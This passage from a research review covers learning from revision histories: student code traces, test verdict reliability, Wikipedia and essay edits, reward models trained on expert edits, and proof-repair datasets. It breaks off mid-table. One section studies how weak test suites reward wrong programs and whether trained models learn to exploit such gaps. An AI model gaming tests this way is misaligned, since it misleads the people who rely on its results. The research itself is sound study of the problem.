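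The Pencil Code traces that Ross and colleagues collected date from 2015 to 2024. They include programs that crashed, but no verdicts on whether a program was correct. A researcher can rerun a program to see whether it crashes, but can't determine this way whether a snowman it draws looks the way the student wanted.

| Collection | Size | Author and order known? | Failures kept? | Judgement of each attempt |
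|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 13.9 million submissions | Yes | Yes, 46% of submissions | Verdict, running time, memory |
| CodeContests | About 12.3 million programs | No | Yes, about 64% of programs | Correct or incorrect |
| Blackbox | 64 million sessions by 2021 | Yes, within one BlueJ profile | Yes, including programs that did not compile | Compiler messages and results of the user's own tests |
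| Pencil Code | 3.8 million traces, 1.3 million usernames | Yes, though some classes shared a username | Yes | None |

Of the four, only CodeNet combines known authors, the order of their attempts and a verdict from tests of the actual task.

### Learning how students revise

Ross and colleagues used the Pencil Code traces to test whether a model benefits from seeing the attempts as well as the result. They further trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, on one of three kinds of data: full traces, only the last program of each trace, or synthetic traces. A synthetic trace builds up to a real trace's final program through small additions, so it never contains a correction. Full traces contain more text than last programs, so the researchers also trained models on smaller samples of traces to equalize the amount of data. Every sequence began with a learned vector for the student,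 so the model could learn that student's habits.

They kept 2% of the students and 2% of the program titles out of training. One test set had known students and known titles in new combinations. The other three had new students with known titles (259,345 traces), known students with new titles (71,799), and new students with new titles (8,814).

The main measure was BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words a generated program shares with the student's real one. With known students and titles, GPT-2 did about as well after training on traces as after training on last programs, and better than after training on synthetic traces. Its programs were also more varied. With a larger model, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, traces had a small advantage over last programs:

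| Test set | BLEU, last programs only | BLEU, traces (same amount of data) |
|---|---|---|
| Known student, known title | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New student, known title | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Known student, new title | 0.042 | 0.059 |

These gains are much smaller than the drop in the last row. Some titles do not describe the program at all, which makes the task harder, but the models seem mainly to have learned how students approach particular assignments.

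The model learned something from the traces about how students work. Ross and colleagues measured backtracking, or how often a student's edit moved a program further from its final form, and found that backtracking in the generated traces correlated with the real students' backtracking. They also trained simple predictors on the model's internal representation of an unfinished trace, which could predict to some extent whether the student would backtrack, how many attempts remained and whether the final program would run. Information about who the student was improved most of these predictions, but not the prediction of whether the final program would run.

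The most practical test was recovery from errors. The researchers took programs that had crashed, by students the model had never seen, and had each model continue the trace. In 60% to 64% of cases, the model trained on real traces reached a program that ran, compared with 39% to 45% for the model trained on synthetic traces. This comparison favors the first model, because the synthetic one had only learned to add lines and couldn't remove a faulty one. A second synthetic model, which had learned to add and delete lines anywhere, made for a fairer comparison, but it reached a running program in only 40% to 41% of cases. Ross and colleagues think this is because random edits are spread evenly across a program, while some parts are more likely to go wrong than others.

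This is the paper's best evidence that real revisions contain something that artificial edits lack. But success meant only that the last program ran without an error, so deleting the command that caused the crash would count as success even if the drawing needed that command. Replacing the student's vector with that of a strong student made more of the programs run, but they looked less like what the student had gone on to write.

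Most of the other measures scored how closely the models resembled students, which matters more for a tutoring system than for a coding assistant. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the results don't show whether a strong coding model would gain anything from the same traces.

Synthetic edits can still help when the goal is better code. Ross and colleagues modelled their synthetic traces on LintSeq, a method from *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2025). LintSeq deletes random lines from a finished program, then uses a linter, a tool that finds errors without running the code, to remove other lines that the deletions broke. Reversing the deletions gives a series of insertions that build the program. Models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters trained on these sequences did at least as well on coding benchmarks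 as models trained on the same finished programs. Some of the benefit of training on edits may therefore come from writing programs in pieces, which requires no human revision history. However, LintSeq's intermediate versions are unfinished rather than wrong, so they supply no near-miss negatives.

Larger models, by contrast, program too well when they imitate beginners. According to *KASER* (2026), recent models such as Qwen2.5-Coder often still write correct code after fine-tuning on real student programs. In *ParaStudent*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) had more success with the same model. Their data came from an introductory course at Berkeley, where students can resubmit until they pass every test and an AI tutor comments on each failure. They trained the model on only 6,911 submissions by 445 students and tested it on students from another semester. Given up to ten of a student's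 earlier attempts at a problem, the model had to write the next one.

On problems that also appeared in training, the share of tests passed by the fine-tuned model's program differed from the real student's by an average of 28 percentage points. The gap was 61 points for GPT-5, which had instructions but no fine-tuning, and 47 and 48 points for two smaller models without this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have worked here partly because the earlier attempts give the model a failing program to continue from. Adding the tutor's comments barely changed the result.

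Niousha and colleagues want to use these simulated students to test a tutor's feedback before real students see it. A model used this way has to reproduce people's mistakes, and revision histories are a natural source of them. Their best model distinguished fairly well between cases where real students used the feedback more successfully and cases where they used it less successfully. It scored about 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the models without fine-tuning scored 0.51 to 0.58.

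### Learning from slower and faster versions

Programmers also revise programs that already work, usually to make them faster. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced PIE, a set of more than 77,000 pairs of C++ programs from CodeNet. Each pair consists of two accepted submissions by one programmer to the same problem, with the later one more than 10% faster. Measured speed, as well as submission order, therefore shows which version is better. Running times vary on ordinary computers, so the researchers timed the programs on a simulated processor.

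After fine-tuning on pairs of slower and faster versions of the same program, including some synthetic pairs, GPT-3.5 made programs 6.86 times faster on average when it had eight tries, compared with 3.66 times for the programmers' own revisions.

A computer can time any program, so a model can also learn from slower and faster versions of code it wrote itself. In *Afterburner* (2025), the gains from SFT and DPO soon levelled off, while reinforcement learning with feedback from running the code kept improving the code's efficiency. Human revision histories are therefore less necessary for teaching speed than for teaching qualities that a computer cannot measure.

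### Do earlier attempts help predict success?

If a history shows where a programmer is heading, earlier attempts should help predict whether the programmer will succeed. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Aware Success Prediction from Multi-Attempt Programming Trajectories*, tested this on 517 submissions in 184 histories from a contest with 15 participants. They trained six models to predict whether the current attempt would pass, whether the next one would, and whether any of the next three would. The input was the current program, either alone or with the one or two before it.

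Including earlier attempts did not consistently improve the models' predictions. For XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, adding the previous attempt raised the correlation between predicted and actual success on the next attempt from 0.33 to 0.63, but lowered the correlation for success within three attempts from 0.63 to zero. These figures come from test sets of only 9 to 18 cases. With two earlier attempts, two of the models predicted the next verdict perfectly, but the test set had five cases and only one success.

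The comparison is also uneven. A first attempt has no predecessor, so models given more history had fewer examples to learn from and were tested on different cases. Participants could also use AI tools, so some revisions may reflect a model's suggestions more than a person's debugging. The study is too small to rule out a benefit from longer histories, but it gives no reason to assume one.

### How far can a developer trust a verdict?

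Verdicts let a model learn from failed programs without copying them. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode on millions of incorrect programs as well as correct ones, adding a line to each problem description that stated whether the program was correct. When they tested AlphaCode on new problems, they always set that line to "correct" so that the model would aim for a correct solution. AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the held-out problems with up to ten submissions each, a strong result in 2022.

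The method depends on accurate verdicts. Tests can prove that a program fails on some input but not that it works on every input, so a rejection is usually more reliable than an acceptance. Li and colleagues judged new programs with tests collected from contest sites. Codeforces, one of their main sources, does not display the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters. When the researchers checked by hand one solution to each of 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved, they found that 62% of the solutions were wrong.

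To fix this, they altered existing test inputs and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. This cut the share of wrong solutions to 4%, but another 42% were correct but too slow. The first program in the opening example, which compares every pair of numbers, could pass such tests because only a long input shows that it is too slow. Verdicts from the contest sites are more reliable because the sites use their complete tests.

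In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the same imbalance in programs written by two Qwen3 models. They judged each program by its problem's public tests. A correct program has to pass these tests, so every rejection was right. Among the programs that passed, about 20% were still wrong on CodeContests, about 25% on LiveCodeBench and about 65% on TACO, two other sets of coding problems.

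They therefore developed a method that trains only on rejections. The model writes 16 programs for each problem, and training makes the rejected ones less likely, with less pressure on programs that have already become unlikely. The update's weight depends on how many programs passed. If four passed, the update has a quarter of its full weight, and if none passed, the model learns nothing from that problem. The researchers compared this method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once.

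| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Rejections only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Training on rejections greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts, but it barely improved the model's first attempts, for which GRPO was much better. A rejection shows what to avoid but not what to write instead. A revision history could show both because it pairs the rejected version with a correction. But Xu and colleagues used only the model's own failures, so it is unclear whether human failures would work as well.

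Some wrong verdicts do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems while deliberately corrupting its test results. In their main experiment, each group of answers had probability p of having all its results reversed. Reversing the results also reverses the update, so on average the model still moves in the right direction, but with 1 − 2p of the original strength, or 60% at p = 0.2. The model scored within one percentage point of a normally trained model at error rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%, although the uncertainty was larger than these differences.

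The pattern of errors also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual test results instead of whole groups, an error rate of 10% lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.852. When they replaced the tests with a small language model as judge, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. The judge accepted most correct programs but also many wrong ones. They tried this only once, however, and could not isolate the cause of the drop.

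Real tests also make systematic errors, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on Python problems using either the three or so original tests for each problem or about a hundred stricter ones. After 400 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the stricter tests was ahead by only 0.20 percentage points, and plausibly by no more than 0.75. Results were similar for two other small models. The wrong programs that earned rewards already appeared in the untrained model's output, and their share did not grow during training. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit such gaps. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments in which deliberately planted errors of this kind made training collapse.

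A developer can look for weak tests before training starts. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. This count predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs. However, the stricter tests can also reject programs because of faults in the tests themselves. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stricter tests had rejected, only about 48% were confirmed to be wrong.

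## Is a revised document a better document?

Automated tests can't determine whether an essay is good, so a developer who trains on document revision histories usually has to assume that each version is better than the one before it.

Anthonio and Roth (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Noun Substitutions in Revision Histories?*, tested whether revised sentences are better on wikiHow, a site of how-to guides that anyone can edit. They compared the first and last versions of sentences in which editors had replaced one or more nouns with related ones, such as "school" with "university". Two graduate students with expertise in linguistics judged which version was better in 499 pairs, or whether the two were equally good. They saw each pair in random order, with no sign of which version was newer.

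| Judgement | First annotator | Second annotator | Both annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised version better | 225 (45%) | 204 (41%) | 153 (31%) |
| Equally good | 207 (41%) | 239 (48%) | 142 (28%) |
| Original better | 67 (13%) | 56 (11%) | 19 (4%) |

The assumption that the revision is better held less than half the time, mostly because the two versions were equally good. When annotators had a preference, they chose the revision 77% or 78% of the time. DPO needs a winner in every pair. If the revision were always labeled the winner, this evidence suggests that nearly half of the pairs would have no real winner, and more than a fifth of the rest would have the wrong one.

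In 88 of the 153 pairs that both annotators thought had improved, the revision corrected a language error, such as a misspelling. The 142 pairs they considered equal were mostly synonyms, like "pictures" and "photos", and 26 differed only in regional spelling. Noun swaps may be unusually likely to leave quality unchanged, so other kinds of edit could improve it more often.

Anthonio and Roth also trained a classifier to tell the revised sentence from the original. It was right for 69% of the test pairs, which shows only that the versions differ in recognisable ways. On the 314 pairs where the annotators agreed, the classifier matched them on only 120. Of the 59 improvements it recognised, 46 corrected a language error. A reward model trained on such pairs might likewise learn mainly to prefer correct spelling and grammar.

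### Edits that are not improvements

Many edits update a text without fixing anything that was wrong with it. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence in which a reported accuracy changes from 78% to 83%. The old sentence was just as well written, and it may have been true at the time. Other edits change the scope. In one abstract the paper examines, the writers added that they had so far applied their method to Brazilian Portuguese. The addition is useful, but the original sentence was not wrong without it.

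Some edits make a text worse, even when the writer is trying to improve it. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (Liu and Litman, 2026) uses 660 pairs of essay drafts by students in grades four to eight, who received feedback between drafts. Of the 4,642 sentences the students added, annotators labelled 397 as irrelevant and 225 as repeating something already in the essay, which together make up 13% of the additions.

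Some Wikipedia editors deliberately damage articles. Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, trained models on 2.5 million revisions of Wikipedia articles, and the models' output included vandalism. Starting from a correct sentence about Europe, a model that received only the latest version eventually added insults about France. Another, which received the last two versions, replaced most of the sentence with random letters and then roughly restored it in the next step.

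Vandalism causes a particular problem for preference training, because undoing it puts the same two texts in the opposite order. Let d be the model's margin in favour of the clean text, the quantity inside σ in DPO's loss. The two pairs together add

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

to the loss, which is smallest when d = 0. If every later version counts as better, the model learns to treat the article and its vandalised version as equally good.

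A longer history makes it easier to recognise a repair. Reid and Neubig measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between for each token. For edits that removed spam, the perplexity of the new text fell from 124 to 68 when they gave the model one additional earlier version.

A developer can also filter out edits that made a document worse. *PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022) excluded Wikipedia edits that were later reverted, as well as edits by bots. A revert is probably the closest Wikipedia comes to labeling an edit wrong, though editors may also revert reasonable changes they disagree with.

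### What the collections label

The main collections of document revisions differ in what they record about each change.

| Collection | Material | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| wikiHow sentences used by Anthonio and Roth | How-to guides | 2.7 million sentences | None |
| WikiRevisions (Reid and Neubig) | Wikipedia articles | 2.5 million revisions | Editors' summaries of their edits |
| PEER's training data (Schick and colleagues) | Wikipedia paragraphs | 7 million edits | Editors' comments and cited sources |
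| IteraTeR (Du and colleagues) | Wikipedia, news and paper abstracts | 196,987 edits | Intentions, 4,018 labelled by people and the rest by a classifier |
| ArgRevision (Liu and Litman) | School essays | About 6,600 edits | The role or relevance of each changed sentence |
| ScholaWrite | Computer science papers | 61,504 edits | The intention behind each edit |

None of these labels directly records whether an edit made the text better, although "irrelevant" and "repeated" in ArgRevision come close. Two other collections include feedback or edits from people other than the writer. Re3 links revisions of scientific papers to their peer reviews, so a developer can look for the criticism that prompted a change, and TETRA contains professional edits to papers.

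*ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed histories. Ten graduate students installed a browser extension that recorded their typing over four months as they wrote five papers, and annotators labeled each edit with one of 15 intentions. The largest category, at 57%, was producing new text, and another 12% of edits aimed at clarity. Only 0.7%, or about 430 edits, corrected or updated scientific content such as numbers and equations. These edits most resemble a programmer's bug fixes, so even a very detailed writing history may contain few corrections of substantive mistakes.

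### How an intention becomes a process label

A comparison of two versions shows where the text changed, and an intention label gives the writer's apparent reason. Du and colleagues describe a revision formally as a set of pairs

R_t = {(a_1, e_1), (a_2, e_2), …}

where each a is one local change between version t − 1 and version t, and each e is its intention. Together, they can support a label for part of the earlier version. If a writer changes "markt" to "market" and the intention is fluency, a developer can mark "markt" as an error. If the accuracy changes from 78% to 83% and the label is "meaning changed", the developer should not mark the old number as an error without checking the facts.

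The table lists each intention's share of edits in the hand-labelled part of IteraTeR, what a developer could reasonably infer from it, and how well a classifier learned to recognise it. Another 1% of edits fitted none of these categories.

| Intention | Share of edits | What it suggests about the old wording | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 40% | Harder to read, but not necessarily wrong | 0.69 |
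| Fluency | 23% | Contained a language error | 0.80 |
| Meaning changed | 22% | Nothing, unless someone checks the content | 0.53 |
| Coherence | 10% | Connected badly with the text around it | 0.32 |
| Style | 3% | Did not suit the writer's taste | 0.13 |

Only fluency edits are fairly dependable evidence that the original text was wrong. Clarity and coherence edits are better suited to preference pairs, and a developer could leave out other types of edit. Even then, an edit's label describes what the writer was trying to do. An edit meant to make a sentence clearer can make it more confusing, so a reliable process label also needs someone to judge the result.

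Intention labels also take a lot of work to collect. Du and colleagues used strict tests to select 11 crowd workers, collected three labels for each edit, and had linguists relabel the edits on which the workers had no majority. The relabeling raised agreement from 0.36 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three final labels still differed for 312 of the 393 coherence edits and 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits. A follow-up, *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022), reports that many edits in the original dataset had in fact changed the meaning.

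Labelling is expensive, so most labelled collections are small. In ArgRevision, only 447 edits rewrote an existing sentence. The rest added or deleted whole sentences, leaving no old and new wording to compare, so Liu and Litman could not use the collection to train a model on single sentences. To work with small collections, they first train a model to recognise the intentions behind edits, then reuse what it has learned when training it to write revisions. This worked better than several other efficient fine-tuning methods.

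### Learning to write like a person, but worse

Le and colleagues tested whether models could learn from the labelled writing histories in ScholaWrite. The models had to predict a writer's next intention from a text in progress. GPT-5, without any training on ScholaWrite, had a weighted F1 of 0.41. That is no better than always guessing "producing new text", which would score about 0.42 if the test data had the same mix of intentions as the whole collection. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.64 after fine-tuning, so the histories contain learnable patterns.

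The researchers then had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revise four paper abstracts, 100 times each, choosing an intention at every step. After fine-tuning on ScholaWrite, the model used about ten different intentions per abstract instead of seven, and it moved between drafting and revising in a more human way. But its writing got worse. All three human judges favoured the original model for fluency and coherence. The fine-tuned model also carried out its chosen intention in only about 16 of 100 steps, versus 38 for the original.

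This was a small test with a small model, but it shows that a model can learn to revise more like human writers without producing better documents.

### Filling in the missing reasons

Schick and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage of labels by having models generate them. Their system, PEER, repeatedly plans an edit, such as "fix grammar errors", carries it out and explains it. PEER learns from Wikipedia edits, and editors' comments can serve as the plans and explanations, but many comments are missing or uninformative.

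Editors' comments, when they exist, help PEER reproduce the real edits. With the editor's comment as its plan, PEER scored 26.2% on a measure of how closely its changes matched the real edit, where 100% is a perfect match. A version trained and tested without plans scored 19.8%.

To fill the gaps, Schick and colleagues trained a second model, PEER-Explain, which sees the text before and after an edit and writes a reason for it. For each edit, it proposes several reasons, e_1 to e_k. The editing model then chooses the one that makes the real edit most likely:

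plan = the e_j that maximises P(x_(t+1) | x_t, D_t, e_j)

Here x_t is the text before the edit, x_(t+1) is the text after it, and D_t is a set of background documents. Replacing all the original comments with plans chosen this way raised the average score on six editing tasks from 42.0 to 43.6. The score compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in a reference answer.

The chosen reason may not be the editor's. The rule favours any description that makes the edit easy to predict, and the easiest way to do that is to reveal what the edit contains. In one example, the words of the edited text had an average probability of 0.16 with the plan "add citation" and 0.26 with "add reference to Napoles et al., 2017". The researchers therefore required 80% of the plans to share no words with the edit. This prevents direct copying, but a plausible plan can still be wrong. PEER-Explain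 could generate a sensible reason for a change that was only a matter of taste, and a developer would then have a false process label instead of none.

A third model, PEER-Undo, generates revision histories for texts that have none. It takes a finished text and predicts what it looked like before the last edit, along with the plan for that edit. The researchers read its output and found that the plans did not match the edits, so they used PEER-Explain to rewrite the plans. Training on these synthetic edits still raised the match with real edits from 4.4% to 8.1% on questions from a gardening forum. However, the earlier versions contain only model-generated faults, so they are not near-miss negatives from human work. Pandit and colleagues' objection to planted errors applies to these faults too.

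### Expert edits as preferences

It should be safer to assume that a revision is better when skilled people edit specifically to improve the text. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction edited by expert writers. The writers removed clichés, needless explanation and awkward phrasing, making about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph also has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing, so the training data doesn't rely only on the order of the versions.

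The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. Some learned to choose the edited paragraph, some to predict the scores, and some to do both. The best was a version of ModernBERT trained on both tasks. ModernBERT is a fairly small model that reads text but does not generate it. The researchers also trained 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, some with another model's written reasons for each judgement.

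For testing, they combined five datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 comparisons:

- **Human or AI:** paragraphs of *New Yorker* fiction, each paired with an AI imitation.
- **Stories:** human and AI stories that experts had ranked.
- **Edited paragraphs:** AI paragraphs from LAMP, with and without edits, that professional writers had ranked.
- **Author or student:** paragraphs by award-winning authors, each paired with a writing student's imitation.
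- **Crowd votes:** pairs of AI answers to creative writing requests from a public website.

The table shows how often each model chose the preferred text, where chance is 50%. The last column is this report's average, which excludes the first dataset.

| Model | Human or AI | Stories | Edited paragraphs | Author or student | Crowd votes | Average | Without "human or AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
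| ModernBERT, trained on edits | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on edits with reasons | 100.0 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
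| o1 | 25.8 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 49.3 |

Several models that were strong at the time scored near chance or below it, largely because they preferred AI writing. GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the published fiction more than 92% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

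Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether their reward model could improve new writing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on the experts' edits to find weak passages, rewrite them and put the changes into the text. These models produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and the reward model scored them all. Nine professional writers then ranked a set of three texts for each draft. Three of them judged each set, without being told which text was which.

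The version with the highest reward had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. A version chosen at random from those that scored at least as well as the draft averaged 2.09, and the draft itself averaged 2.26. Imitating expert edits helped only a little, while choosing among the results with the reward model helped much more. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons. Agreement rose from 55% when its scores differed by half a point or less to 80% when they differed by more than three points.

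The reward model also gave sensible scores to partly revised paragraphs. When the researchers applied an expert's edits one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model had trained only on paragraphs with either all of the edits or none of them. This is some evidence that whole-document preferences can yield a signal for each step.

### What do rewards trained on edits measure?

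Each training pair in LAMP consists of a piece of AI writing and an expert's edit of it. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn what makes prose good, or it could learn to spot the habits of AI prose that these experts tend to remove. The near-perfect score on the "human or AI" dataset doesn't show which it learned, because a plain AI detector scores just as well. Without that dataset, the best reward model's lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4.

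Part of the benchmark also rests on an assumption much like "revised means better". For "human or AI" and "author or student", the researchers assumed that the published author's version was better, without having anyone compare the paragraphs. The assumption is reasonable on average, but it means a model can score well on these parts by recognising who wrote a text.

The "edited paragraphs" result is better evidence that the reward model learned something about quality, because professional writers ranked those texts and the reward model scored 72.6%, compared with 56.5% for the detector. However, the new paragraphs come from the same collection as the training data. On "author or student", where both texts are human, the best reward model scored 67.3%, about the same as o1 and o3, and several of the Llama versions scored below chance. On crowd votes, the reward model did no better than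 chance, perhaps because ordinary users and professional writers want different things.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench to test writing preferences without the easy signals of quality. It has 1,800 pairs of AI-written creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt, and excluded pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better.

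Four ordinary reward models, which output a score without any reasoning, chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen language models used as judges averaged 53.9%. The Skywork model's average on the Writing Quality benchmark is also about 53% when "human or AI" is left out. General reward models seem to rely heavily on signals other than prose quality.

The 52.7% average needs some caution. Two of the four reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like an error in the results table, although leaving out both sets of scores raises the average only to 54.7%. The control for length is also incomplete, since the preferred texts vary much more in length than the rejected ones. Higher scores are possible, since a reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, though two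 others of this type scored between 50% and 63%.

Ying and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on edits, so we don't know whether one would do better than 53% on their pairs. The test would be informative because every text in it comes from an AI model, so detecting AI writing would not help. Until someone runs it, the best-supported use for these rewards is choosing among edited versions of an AI draft, which is the use the nine writers checked.

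Chakrabarty and colleagues found that edited AI text was not enough to teach their model about excellent human writing. Before using the model to compare authors with AI, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each with a score of 7.5. They based these scores on who wrote the paragraphs.

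## What remains of failed proof attempts?

Proofs are easier to judge than essays because a program can check a proof written in a formal language. Proof assistants such as Coq (recently renamed Rocq), Lean and Isabelle do this. The user states a theorem and then enters commands called tactics, which reduce it to simpler goals. After each tactic, the proof assistant shows the remaining goals or an error message. A small trusted core checks the finished proof.

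Carrott, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *CoqPyt*, give an example of an attempt that is one step short. The theorem concerns two joined lists. Reversing the whole should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. Near the end, Coq needs to establish that

(rev l2 ++ rev l1) ++ [a] = rev l2 ++ (rev l1 ++ [a])

where rev reverses a list and ++ joins two lists. The attempt uses the tactic `reflexivity`, which works only if Coq can compute both sides to the same expression. Coq rejects it because the brackets differ. The corrected attempt first moves the brackets with `rewrite app_assoc`, then uses `reflexivity` as before, and Coq accepts it.

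The rejected attempt is a good near-miss negative example, but it also shows why an error location is not a step label. The error message points to `reflexivity`, which the corrected proof keeps, but the mistake was omitting the line before it.

If a proof assistant accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows as stated, whereas a contest site can accept a wrong program. A rejection shows only that the attempt failed, and the theorem may still be true.

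### Recording the drafts

Proof assistants constantly report whether proof attempts succeed, but hardly anyone saves the results. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, contains finished proofs but not the errors their authors encountered while writing them. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) listed the lack of data on how people change their proofs as an obstacle to better tools, and noted that such data could provide both positive and negative examples for machine learning.

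In *REPLICA* (2020), Ringer, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues describe a tool that records everything a user sends to Coq. They collected a month of work from eight intermediate to expert users and could reconstruct hundreds of sessions. According to Ringer's doctoral thesis, *Proof Repair* (2021), when a proof broke, these users fixed it 75% of the time by going back to something above the proof, such as a specification (a precise statement of what a program should do). In one case, an expert changed the form of three assumptions in a lemma and made similar changes to ten other definitions and lemmas. Five proofs broke, and the expert gave up on four of them.

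*What's in a Proof?* (Jain, Barke and colleagues, 2025) recorded experts in more detail but for a much shorter time. The participants were eight people at Microsoft Research, four using F* and four using Verus. In both languages, programmers write specifications and proofs alongside the code, and an automatic solver checks them. Six participants had designed or maintained the language they used. Each worked on two or three small problems, such as binary search, in a session planned to last about 90 minutes. The researchers logged more than 18,000 events, including every edit, every call to the verifier with its output, and pauses.

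These experts also went back to their specifications when a proof stalled, to correct them or to make the proof easier. In Verus, specifications took up most of the first quarter of a task and about 10% of the time in each later quarter. Jain and colleagues do not count how often a failed proof led to such a change. They say the earlier Coq study found that more than 75% of proof attempts required new definitions or specifications, but Ringer's figure covers only repairs to broken proofs, and what changed was not always a definition or specification.

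The logs contain information that the finished files lack. Jain and colleagues grouped the 17 task attempts by working style. All three failed attempts were among the eight in which people called the verifier most aggressively and wrote the least specification early on. People who are stuck may check more often, so this doesn't show that checking less would have helped.

Experts also turn off parts of the check on purpose. One participant's routine was to write the specification, add `assume(false)`, and then work through the proof piece by piece. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the verifier accepts whatever comes after that line. A developer who trains on such logs has to treat these versions as unfinished, even though they passed verification.

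### When the statement is at fault

These habits cause trouble for step labels. Ringer's thesis uses a function called `zip`, which pairs up the elements of two lists. In a hypothetical revision history, someone tries to prove that the result is always as long as the first list. The attempt fails because the claim is false, since pairing a list of three with a list of one gives a single pair. The person then adds the condition that both lists have the same length and finishes the proof.

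Anyone comparing only the two proofs would blame the tactics that changed, but the fault was in the statement, and each tactic may have been a sensible step towards an impossible goal. The two versions also don't make a proper preference pair, because they address different theorems and so are not two answers to the same task.

A statement can also be true but poorly worded for the verifier. One Verus expert spent most of a task on a property of parts of a list, then rewrote it using "for all", and the new version "worked immediately". It would be a mistake to mark the old wording as false.

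So a training set of proof histories needs to include each version of the definitions and statements around a proof. A developer could then at least see whether the statement changed between two attempts and, if it did, leave that pair out when labelling tactics. If Ringer's figure holds more widely, this would remove a large share of the repairs.

### Repairs from version control

Code repositories contain more data than a month of logging produces. For *Proof Repair Infrastructure for Supervised Models* (2023), Reichel, Henderson and colleagues gathered commits from open-source Coq projects and matched the old and new versions of each definition and proof. The work was slow, partly because the existing tools were not designed for it. The first public sample, the *PRISM Proof Repair Dataset* (2023), contained about 200 unique changes.

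Many repairs of this kind respond to a change elsewhere. For example, before Coq version 8.7, a developer redefined the function that converts integers to real numbers, which broke 18 proofs in Coq's standard library and many more in other people's projects. One proof failed at a line that had previously worked, and the developer repaired it by first applying a new lemma that connects the old definition with the new one. The repair did not correct a mistake in reasoning, since the proof had been correct for the old library.

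When a library update breaks a proof, the broken and repaired versions are still useful for teaching a model to update proofs. They would be misleading as a process label, because they would mark a correct argument as an error. A developer can identify these cases by checking whether the old proof passes with the library version its author used. Many authors probably commit a proof only once it works, in which case their real mistakes never reach the repository.

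The size of a commit doesn't show why the change was needed. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) follows the repair of proofs about a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory. One old proof failed because an assumption behind it was no longer true, and someone had to choose a new assumption. From commit statistics alone, this would have looked like routine maintenance.

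### Making failures on purpose

Few failed human proof attempts are on record, so Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) created failed proofs artificially in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*. They damaged 39,492 correct Lean proofs in four ways and kept the versions that Lean rejected. The resulting dataset, APRIL, has 260,125 failed proofs.

| Kind of damage | How the researchers made it | Failed proofs |
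|---|---|---|
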